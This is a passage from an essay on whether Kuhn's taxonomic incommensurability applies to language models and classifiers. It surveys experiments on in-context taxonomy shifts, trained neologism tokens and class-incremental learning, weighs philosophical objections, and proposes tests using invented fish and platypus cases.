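Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B to extend a property from one thing, E1, more readily to E2 than to E3. They then wrote prompts whose examples grouped E1 with E3 instead. As the examples repeated, the models came to extend the property more readily to E3. Without conflicting examples, the models used the grouping learned in training, even for properties that appeared only in the prompt.

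A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the old taxonomy returns as soon as the prompt is gone. The model does better here than the models in the conflict experiment, which lost one taxonomy while learning the other. As with the bilingual, the same name leads to different expectations in different conversations.

The model is only partly like a bilingual, however. A bilingual has learned both lexicons and only needs to be reminded which one is in use, whereas the prompt had to supply the second grouping from scratch each time, much as a glossary does for someone reading a foreign text. The change was also gradual, with E3 overtaking E2 as examples accumulated. For part of the way, the model gave weight to both groupings at once, which is the confusion Kuhn warned bilinguals about.

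A better imitation of the bilingual would learn both taxonomies in training, each with its own cue. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, studied a small version of this problem. In one garden, people had to accept or reject pictures of trees by how leafy they were, and in the other by how many branches they had. The categories "leafy" and "many-branched" cross, since some trees belong to both and others to only one. People did better when they practised one garden at a time, whereas standard networks forget the first task if they learn the two in turn. When the researchers changed the network so that each task's cue switched on different parts of it, it learned both tasks in turn without forgetting.

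So a network can keep two crossing classifications if it is given a cue for which one to use. Clemente and colleagues point out that people do this with Pluto. They know that it once counted as a planet and no longer does, and they remember when each classification applied. To test whether the network, like a bilingual, has to keep track of which classification it is using, we could give it the wrong cue, or none, and count how often it answers from the wrong one.

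### A new word in a frozen model

Another way to add a kind is to give a language model an invented word and train only the list of numbers that represents it, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) did in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The rest of the model doesn't change, so its output is guaranteed to be the same as before if nobody uses the word.

They argue that people need new words for concepts that only machines have. As an example, they trained a word for what the language model Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers out of 5, and they trained the word to favour the high-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma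 tends to give everything a 4.

If Gemma's good answers included some that people think are bad and left out some that people think are good, Gemma's category and people's would cross. Only Gemma scored the answers in this experiment, so we can't tell whether they do. It would be easy to find out by having people score the same answers.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple features of answers, such as being short or flattering. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that made it answer in one sentence. One suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" seems to have nothing to do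 with brevity. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the median from 37 to 4.

Two models use "lack" to mean "brief", a sense the word doesn't have for people. But people already have the concept of a brief answer and can translate this use of "lack" with one word, so the taxonomies don't clash. The other trained words also mostly name properties of answers. These categories can overlap without conflict, since an answer can be both short and flattering.

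In other work, new words also depend on the old vocabulary. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trained a word for "hallucinations" (false answers that sound plausible) from definitions alone. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 28.7% of questions normally and on 21.9% when told not to generate what the new word meant. The rate was 19.1% when the instruction used the ordinary English word instead, and 21.6% when the prompt included all the definitions. The new word thus worked about as well as existing words, which is unsurprising because existing words had defined it.

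*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) models a new word as a mixture of a few existing ones. Under this account, the number of examples needed to learn the word grows in proportion to the number of words in the mixture. A language model trained on French might learn "mat" as a mixture of "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette". That mixture would be useful, but it would not by itself determine which tapis are mats.

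New words in frozen models are all additions because the researchers let nothing else change, so the survival of the old kinds is no evidence against Kuhn. When researchers train the rest of the model too, the changes may lie outside the new word. In one model in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the numbers for the new word stayed close to those for "thing", yet the trained model scored lower for danger than the original model when given "thing". The paper attributes the lower score to the trained model's internal processing, not to the numbers for the new word.

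Frozen models could still be a useful test if we measured how well the new word works. In the planted taxonomy, we could train one word for the crossing pair {1, 3} and another for the half {1, 2, 3, 4}, which crosses nothing. The members of each group share four properties, so the crossing pair isn't at a disadvantage in that respect. We would then give one member of each group a new property and see how far it spreads to the group's other members when we use the word. If the word for the crossing pair worked badly while the model was frozen and well once we let the old kinds change, we would have good evidence that the kind requires a redesign.

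### New classes in image classifiers

Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) explain in *CLEO* that image classifiers usually learn new classes under the assumption that these never overlap with old ones. This assumption excludes a clash, and they relax it only to let an old class split into narrower ones, as when "vehicle" gives rise to "bicycle".

Their method for protecting the old classes would have trouble with a crossing class. Suppose the old classifier gives a picture a 0.9 probability of being a vehicle, and the new one gives 0.7 for bicycle and 0.2 for the other vehicles combined. The method adds 0.7 and 0.2 before comparing the two classifiers, so it finds no disagreement and leaves the new class alone. But if we add "sea animal" to a classifier that already has "mammal" and "fish", a probability of 0.7 for "sea animal" belongs partly under "mammal" and partly under "fish",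 and the method has no rule for dividing it.

In practice, new classes sometimes break up old ones. Lin and colleagues examined two versions of Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes that its makers relabelled from 66 classes to 116. Most of the differences are refinements, but the new version also merges some old classes, and objects from one old class may end up in different new ones. A new class crosses two old ones if it takes some objects from each and leaves others behind. Lin and colleagues did not count such cases, but someone could, because the labels for both versions exist. Training a classifier on one version and then the other would test Kuhn's prediction on categories that people drew up for practical reasons.

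### Things that fit two kinds

The platypus forced a redesign because it fitted two existing kinds, and we can give a model a similar case. A classifier with a separate sigmoid output for each kind would distinguish an animal that fits both kinds from one that fits neither, whereas a softmax output can be the same for the two animals.

The planted taxonomy allows a stricter test, which nobody seems to have tried. We could teach one copy of the model about a ninth thing that, like the platypus, mixes properties from separate groups: the two common to all eight things, the two that belong to one half, and the two that belong to a pair in the other half. For comparison, another copy would learn about a thing that has all six shared properties of an existing pair, like a new species of duck. Both new things have six shared properties, so the training texts can be equally long.

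We would then test how adding each animal affects the old groups. If adding the platypus weakens induction within them and adding the duck does not, the model has had to change its kinds to accommodate the platypus. We would also teach the model a new property of something in each half and measure how far the model extends it to the platypus.

I suspect that a model would often put the platypus halfway between the two kinds. If learning that a partner has a property normally raises the probability by 0.40, it might rise by about 0.20 for the platypus, whichever half the property came from. A network can represent something as partly like two kinds without moving either of them, which the naturalists' taxonomy did not allow. This would be a real difference from Kuhn's account and would make additions easier. But it would not help when the two kinds lead to opposite expectations, because a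 probability of 0.5 that the platypus lays eggs leaves the question undecided.

Later naturalists classified the platypus as a mammal by changing what they expected of mammals in general. We can look for the same change in a model by asking it about an unfamiliar mammal before and after the model learns about the platypus. If the model then assigns a lower probability to the animal bearing live young, learning about the platypus has changed the kind "mammal" and not just added an exception.

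*TAXI* (2024) edits a language model to class a pitbull as a cat, without mentioning any properties of cats, and then checks whether the model also gives the pitbull a cat's properties. This moves one animal between two existing categories. To test a redesign, we would have to change a category's boundary and check what the model then predicts about all its members.

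## Whether a crossing amounts to incommensurability

Suppose two kinds pass every check: they cross, they support conflicting expectations, no mistake or ambiguity explains the difference, and neither system can take in the other's kind without changing its own. Some philosophers would still refuse to call the two systems incommensurable. Most of their objections are older than language models, but a few are easier to settle for a model than for Ptolemy, because researchers can query the model.

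### Rebuilding a kind from smaller pieces

The common refinement of two classifications of the same things groups two things together exactly when both classifications do. For Ptolemy and Copernicus it has five groups: the five planets on both lists, the Sun, the Moon, the Earth, and the fixed stars. The first three groups together make up Ptolemy's planets, so a Copernican can define them as "a planet other than the Earth, or the Sun, or the Moon". This definition seems to give Copernicans a way to state Ptolemaic claims, which Kuhn thought they lacked.

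But the method works for any combination of groups. Five groups can combine in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways, and each combination has an equally exact definition, including "the Moon or a fixed star". People have treated hardly any of the 31 as kinds, so an exact definition is not enough to make a combination a kind.

A follower of Kuhn can therefore accept the definition and deny that it names a kind. McDowell argues roughly this in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*. McDowell thinks a modern phrase that applies to the same things as the Greek word for "planet" is a good translation, but that given what we now know, we can't consistently use it along with the system it came from. Kuhn was stricter about what counts as a translation.

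Andersen (2006), in *How to recognize intruders in your niche*, helps to explain what the phrase lacks. Andersen follows the philosopher Nelson Goodman in calling a hypothesis projectible if it has some confirmed cases, some unexamined ones and no counterexamples. For a kind to support such hypotheses, its members must share more features than we need to pick them out. Someone who identifies a duck by its neck and beak can then expect it to be brown. A Copernican who has identified one of the seven bodies can't then tell what it circles, since the Moon circles the Earth, Mars circles the Sun, and the Sun circles neither.

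The seven Ptolemaic planets do support some inductions as a group. Seen from the Earth, they all stay within the zodiac, a narrow band of sky, and a Copernican making a calendar could use that. The phrase that groups them supports expectations about where to look for a body, but the dispute was about how the bodies move.

The phrase can also misclassify new cases. In 1610 Galileo saw four bodies circling Jupiter. They wander against the fixed stars, so they arguably count as planets by Ptolemy's standard, but the Copernican phrase excludes them. We should therefore test any such definition on cases that weren't used to write it.

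The Kuhnian reply predicts that a model can learn to apply the definition correctly without extending new properties to the things it covers. Take the two invented models that classify fish differently. Model A counts dolphins but not eels as fish, and model B counts eels but not dolphins. In A's vocabulary, B's kind is "a fish other than a dolphin, or an eel". We could call this kind "dreeb" and check that A correctly sorts animals into dreebs and others. We would then tell A that trout are dreebs and have an unfamiliar hormone, and ask whether other dreebs have it too.

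| Model | Rise for dolphins | Rise for eels | Eels minus dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the definition | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| A, with the definition | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The definition moved A from −0.35 to −0.28, a shift of 0.07, or 10% of the 0.70 that originally separated it from B. This percentage should be close to 100 if redefinition is enough, and close to zero if the Kuhnian view is right.

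Merely mentioning eels in the definition might account for the 10%. To test this, we could define another invented word as "a fish other than a salmon, or an owl" and measure how far A extends a trout's new property to owls. If this arbitrary definition has as large an effect, the effect is not specific to the definition of "dreeb".

A figure near 100% would need a further check, because A might have switched to B's taxonomy for the whole conversation, as a bilingual speaker switches languages. We could then tell A, in the same conversation, that trout are fish and have a second property. If A extends this property to dolphins but not to eels, it is using both kinds in the same conversation, and the redefinition has worked. We should then withdraw the claim that the two models are incommensurable, even though their kinds cross.

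### Disagreeing about the same things

Scientific realists hold that science makes progress towards the truth about a world that exists independently of our theories. Their objection is different, and depends on distinguishing what a term means from what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus. The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued in 1967 that two theories can contradict each other as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the terms differ in meaning.

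Sankey, in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, adds that two theories can be compared even if their terms refer to only some of the same things. Kinds that cross always share some members. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers both counted Mars as a planet, so their accounts of how planets move couldn't both be right about Mars.

Kuhn drew the much more radical conclusion that, because we can't state Aristotle's claims about force and motion in our own lexicon, we have no common measure for deciding whose claims are closer to the truth. In an earlier paper, *Incommensurability*, Sankey accepts that the no-overlap principle can block translation but rejects Kuhn's conclusion. A scientific lexicon is a small special vocabulary inside an ordinary language, and we can use the rest of the language to talk about both lexicons. For example, we can say in ordinary English that some of the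 bodies Ptolemy called planets do not circle the Earth.

This seems right, and it describes what researchers do when they compare models. To report that model A infers that dolphins have a hormone because trout do, they need words for trout, dolphins and hormones, but they don't have to adopt A's kind "fish".

In the later paper, Sankey goes further, arguing that if incommensurability means that we can't compare what two theories say about the world, there are few cases or none. If it only means that we can't translate one special vocabulary into another, cases may exist, but then "one wonders what all the fuss was about".

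The controversy was largely about whether scientists choose between theories rationally, and the narrower claim gives little reason to doubt that they do. It still matters for someone using a model. A person who reads A's word "fish" as the ordinary English word will draw wrong conclusions about dolphins, and adding a definition may not correct A's own predictions. Our procedure tests for this problem, which is more modest than the one that worried philosophers in the 1960s.

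### Gold, water and the causal theory of reference

Realists also need to explain how a word can keep referring to the same things while beliefs about them change. According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, people fix a word's reference by applying it to a sample. The word then refers to whatever is of the same kind as the sample, even if nobody yet knows what makes it that kind. On this view, "water" already referred to H₂O before anyone knew about hydrogen. If "planet" worked in the same way, the two sides might have been talking about the same kind, and at least one of them would have been mistaken about its members.

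Kuhn thought the theory worked well for names. We can follow Mars or the Sun through the Copernican revolution because each is a single body with a continuous history. But Kuukkanen reports that Kuhn denied we can do the same for the kind "planet", because the word referred to a different collection of bodies before and after the revolution. Kuhn called it incoherent to say that planets go around the Earth in Ptolemy's system and around the Sun in Copernicus's. Kuukkanen explains that if "planets" keeps Ptolemy's meaning throughout, it includes the Sun, which would then have to go around itself.

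Kuhn also thought that one sample rarely fixes a kind. Suppose someone shows us the moving needle of an electrical instrument and says that the cause is "electric charge". We still couldn't recognise electric charge in a thunderstorm, and we might wrongly apply the term to a magnet, which can move the needle too. We need several examples of the kind, and examples of things we might confuse with it.

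Some kind terms nearly fit the causal theory. McDowell describes Kuhn's contrast between "gold", which nearly fits, and "water", which doesn't. People in many cultures could recognise gold, and they went on applying the word to nearly the same samples after chemists discovered its atomic number. But in 1750 chemists regarded being liquid as essential to water. H₂O can also be ice or steam, so "H₂O" doesn't pick out what they called water. Chemists could treat all three as one substance only after they had stopped using solid, liquid and gas as chemical categories, in the 1780s. Kuhn called such a change a redubbing. On this account, a critic who uses the causal theory to reject incommensurability also has to show, in each case, that no redubbing took place.

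Sankey agrees that the simplest version of the causal theory fails. If a visitor to Mars points at a catlike animal and calls it a "schmat", pointing alone can't settle whether the word names a species, a sex or animals in general, so the visitor has to add a description. And if "phlogiston" meant whatever causes burning, it would refer to oxygen, which isn't what the chemists who believed in phlogiston had in mind. In Sankey's own version, descriptions therefore help determine what a word refers to, and later use can change it. This allows for the changes Kuhn described, though Sankey expects them to happen piecemeal.

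For two classifiers, a photograph is the counterpart of Mars. Both can process the same file, so we can follow it from one to the other even if they put it in different kinds. We can't follow the kinds themselves in this way. A classifier also learns from many examples and contrasts, much as Kuhn required, and nobody baptises the unnamed groups that form inside it. The causal theory is more plausible for output labels. The designers took the word "fish" from people, so we could say that it refers to fish in the ordinary sense and that A is wrong about dolphins. This fits the earlier presumption that a departure from human usage is an error when the category came from people.

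Kuukkanen and McDowell disagree about what Kuhn thought a kind term refers to. Kuukkanen thinks it refers to the set of the kind's members. This is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's claim that reference stays fixed between redubbings, because the set would be different if some tigers had never been born. McDowell thinks the structure stays fixed, such as gold's place among the metals and the empty space between them. McDowell's reading suits the comparison of models better, because on the set reading every newly discovered mouse lemur changes the kind "primate", and every new photograph changes a classifier's kinds.

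### A change of reference without a clash

Mizrahi argues in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that a change of reference doesn't prove taxonomic incommensurability. In biology "kid" refers to a young goat and in everyday speech to a child, but nobody concludes that biology and everyday speech are incommensurable.

Mizrahi is right about this, but Kuhn was concerned with kinds that cross, and the two in this example don't, because no child is a young goat. A dictionary can list both senses, and our check for ambiguity would have removed the case.

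A second argument is about words that scientists drop. Supporters of phlogiston had difficulty explaining why some metals grow heavier when heated in air, since the metals were supposed to be giving off phlogiston. Mizrahi suggests that they could have added oxygen to the old theory by saying that the metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen. Kuhn's claim, as McDowell reports it, is that adding the terms of phlogiston theory to modern chemistry would change what it is to be an element. These claims could both be true, since they concern additions in opposite directions. When comparing two models, it therefore makes sense to try adding each one's categories to the other's.

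Mizrahi also asks what evidence could show that two sets of concepts are incompatible, since nobody can observe a concept. If the only evidence is that the words changed their reference, we can't use the incompatibility to explain that change. This is a difficulty for historians, who have only the texts. With a model, we can find out which animals it labels as fish and then test how it extends new properties to them. These are separate pieces of evidence because the two results could disagree.

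Finally, Mizrahi argues that a few examples from physics and chemistry don't show how science usually changes. In physiology, for example, Galen's ancient theory required connections between arteries and veins. William Harvey couldn't find them in the seventeenth century, but Marcello Malpighi later saw them under a microscope, and the old concept was added to the new theory. Similarly, one clash between two models over fish wouldn't show how often they clash.

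### Describing a scheme we can't translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more basic objection in 1974. As Fazi summarises it in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, we can recognise something as a language only if we can understand part of it, so any language we recognise must already be partly translatable. There is also no neutral standpoint from which to judge that two schemes have no common measure. Kuhn himself seems to prove the point, since he explained in modern English what Aristotle meant by "motion".

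Kuhn answered that we can learn a term without being able to translate it. This answer depends on a narrow definition of translation. McDowell quotes Kuhn's requirement that the target language must exist beforehand and that translating must leave the meanings of its words unchanged. English readers who learn Aristotle's word from examples and explanations have acquired a new term, so by this definition nobody has translated it for them.

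Davidson's argument succeeds against the idea of a system that has nothing in common with ours. If none of a network's groups resembled any group we could recognise, and none helped to predict anything, we would have little reason to say it classified things at all. But we could identify A's kind "fish" because it includes trout, salmon and herring, as ours does. A crossing requires this sort of overlap, so Davidson's argument doesn't apply to it.

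### Statements that are neither true nor false

Wang thinks that Kuhn should have dropped translation altogether, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. Wang's alternative starts from Kuhn's suggestion that we evaluate a statement in two stages, first asking whether it is a candidate for being true or false, and only then whether the evidence supports it. On Wang's reconstruction, two scientific languages are incommensurable when central statements of one are neither true nor false in the other because the languages' taxonomies don't match.

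One of Wang's examples is the order of events in time. Suppose something happens on the Sun, and one minute later, by our clocks, something happens on the Earth. For Newton, the statement "The event on the Sun came first" is true regardless of the observer. In relativity, the order of two events depends on the observer if light couldn't have travelled from one to the other in the time between them. Light takes about eight minutes to reach us from the Sun, so for some observers the event on the Earth came first. Someone who uses Einstein's theory will therefore say that the statement has no truth value until we specify an observer.

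Wang connects this with the rule that nobody may assert both a statement and its denial. The rule forces a choice only if one of the two is true. Wang argues that a Western doctor who hears that too much yin in the spleen causes pain doesn't choose the denial, because the denial would still be a claim about yin.

This account fits the order of events better than it fits a crossing. Copernicans thought it was false that Mars circles the Earth, and model B would treat "dolphins are fish" as false too. Wang argues that mismatched taxonomies lead to missing truth values because the two languages describe separate sets of possible worlds. But Wang also quotes Kuhn describing these sets as "largely but never entirely overlapping". If so, many statements about the disputed things will have a truth value in both languages.

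We can still look for missing truth values in a language model if we don't confuse them with uncertainty. We would measure how likely the model is to accept a statement and how likely it is to accept a denial that makes the same assumptions.

| Response | Accepts the statement | Accepts the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it true | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Is unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rejects the question | 0.05 | 0.05 |

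Existing scientific terms would be a poor test, because a model may reject questions about phlogiston just as modern chemists do in its training text. It would be better for researchers to introduce new kinds during training and teach two models different taxonomies of the same things. If one model rejected questions that the other answered confidently, this would support Wang's account. But a crossing that produced only disagreement about the answers could still satisfy Kuhn's no-overlap condition, so it seems better to treat missing truth values as additional evidence of incommensurability than as a requirement for it.

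### Hallucinations and shared worlds

The media theorist Shane Denson applied Davidson's argument to language models in a reply to Fazi. Fazi had argued that a language model builds "a world" of its own out of relations between words, distinct from "the world" that people talk about. As Fazi reports it, Denson argues that when we call a model's hallucination an error, we assume that it is about the world we live in. If the model's world were separate from ours, we couldn't recognise its errors as errors.

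Fazi answers that the error exists only for the people reading the text. The model produces a probable continuation in the same way whether the result is true or false. People and models exchange text without necessarily exchanging meanings. Fazi therefore distinguishes three worlds, one belonging to people, one to machines, and a third that they might come to share.

Denson is right that finding an error requires something in common, but a common set of things is enough. We and A are dealing with the same animals, so we can see that A's predictions about dolphins fail. We and A may still sort those animals into different kinds.

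Fazi's position seems too strong in one respect, because some failures don't depend on a human reader's point of view. If A predicts that dolphins have gills, examining a dolphin will show that they don't. Fazi also infers incommensurability from how different machines and people are, including their lack of any shared experience, but Kuhn's late version requires a particular mismatch between particular kinds. Two systems that work very differently could still have the same taxonomy, and two copies of one network trained on different labels could have conflicting ones.

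### What two classifiers compete over

Critics of Kuhn also asked what proponents of incommensurable theories could be disagreeing about. If the two sides describe different worlds, they might be no more in conflict than astrophysicists and immunologists. Kuhn's late work made the question harder, because he came to think that incommensurability also separates neighbouring specialties that coexist without conflict.

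Andersen considers two familiar answers. Realists say that the theories refer to the same objects, but this assumes that the world is already divided into objects and kinds, which Kuhn denied. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene says that the theories aim at roughly the same part of a world that exists apart from our concepts. Andersen objects that we could never establish that it is the same part, since Hoyningen-Huene also holds that we have no access to that world.

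Andersen's own answer is that competing theories share features but bundle them into kinds differently. The kind "duck", for example, joins a short neck, a rounded beak and brown plumage. Two theories compete when their bundles have some features in common but not all, which leads people using them to sort things differently and expect different behaviour. Ptolemy's astronomy and astronomy after Kepler compete in this way. The theories needn't have a common history, since Chinese and Western astronomy could also compete. Astrophysics and health physics share many concepts, such as radiation, but they don't compete because their bundles don't overlap outside those concepts.

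Two kinds conflict only if their bundles of features lead to expectations that can't all be true. A shared member or feature isn't enough by itself. The bundles for "mammal" and "Arctic animal" might both include fur, but nobody has to choose between the two kinds.

Hoyningen-Huene's difficulty doesn't arise for the images on which two classifiers are tested, because we can open the files and confirm that both received the same ones. The classifiers may also share a list of labels, though people wrote the list. We have to find out whether they share features. We could cover the necks in photographs of waterfowl and count how often each classifier changes its label, then do the same for the beaks. If covering the necks affects both classifiers and covering the beaks affects only one, they share the neck feature but not the beak feature.

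Suppose two classifiers share none of the features they use for recognition. One recognises fish by the texture of the skin and the other by the outline of the body, and their kinds cross. Andersen's account would treat them as not competing if we looked only at these features, but her bundles also include the features people expect of something once they have identified it. If we train both classifiers to predict from a few examples whether an animal has gills, and they make opposite predictions about dolphins, then gills are a feature they share and the two compete. If each classifier only returns a label, they compete mainly because a researcher has set them to fill in the same list.

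When two models compete, we can compare how well their predictions turn out, though this may not produce a single winner. Sankey notes that Kuhn came to accept a stable set of standards for judging theories, including accuracy and breadth, but no fixed rule for weighing them. Suppose we ask A and B 100 questions about the properties of sea animals and allow them to decline any question. A answers 60 and gets 57 right and 3 wrong. B answers 90 and gets 77 right and 13 wrong. B has 20 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, so A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which depends on what we want the model for.
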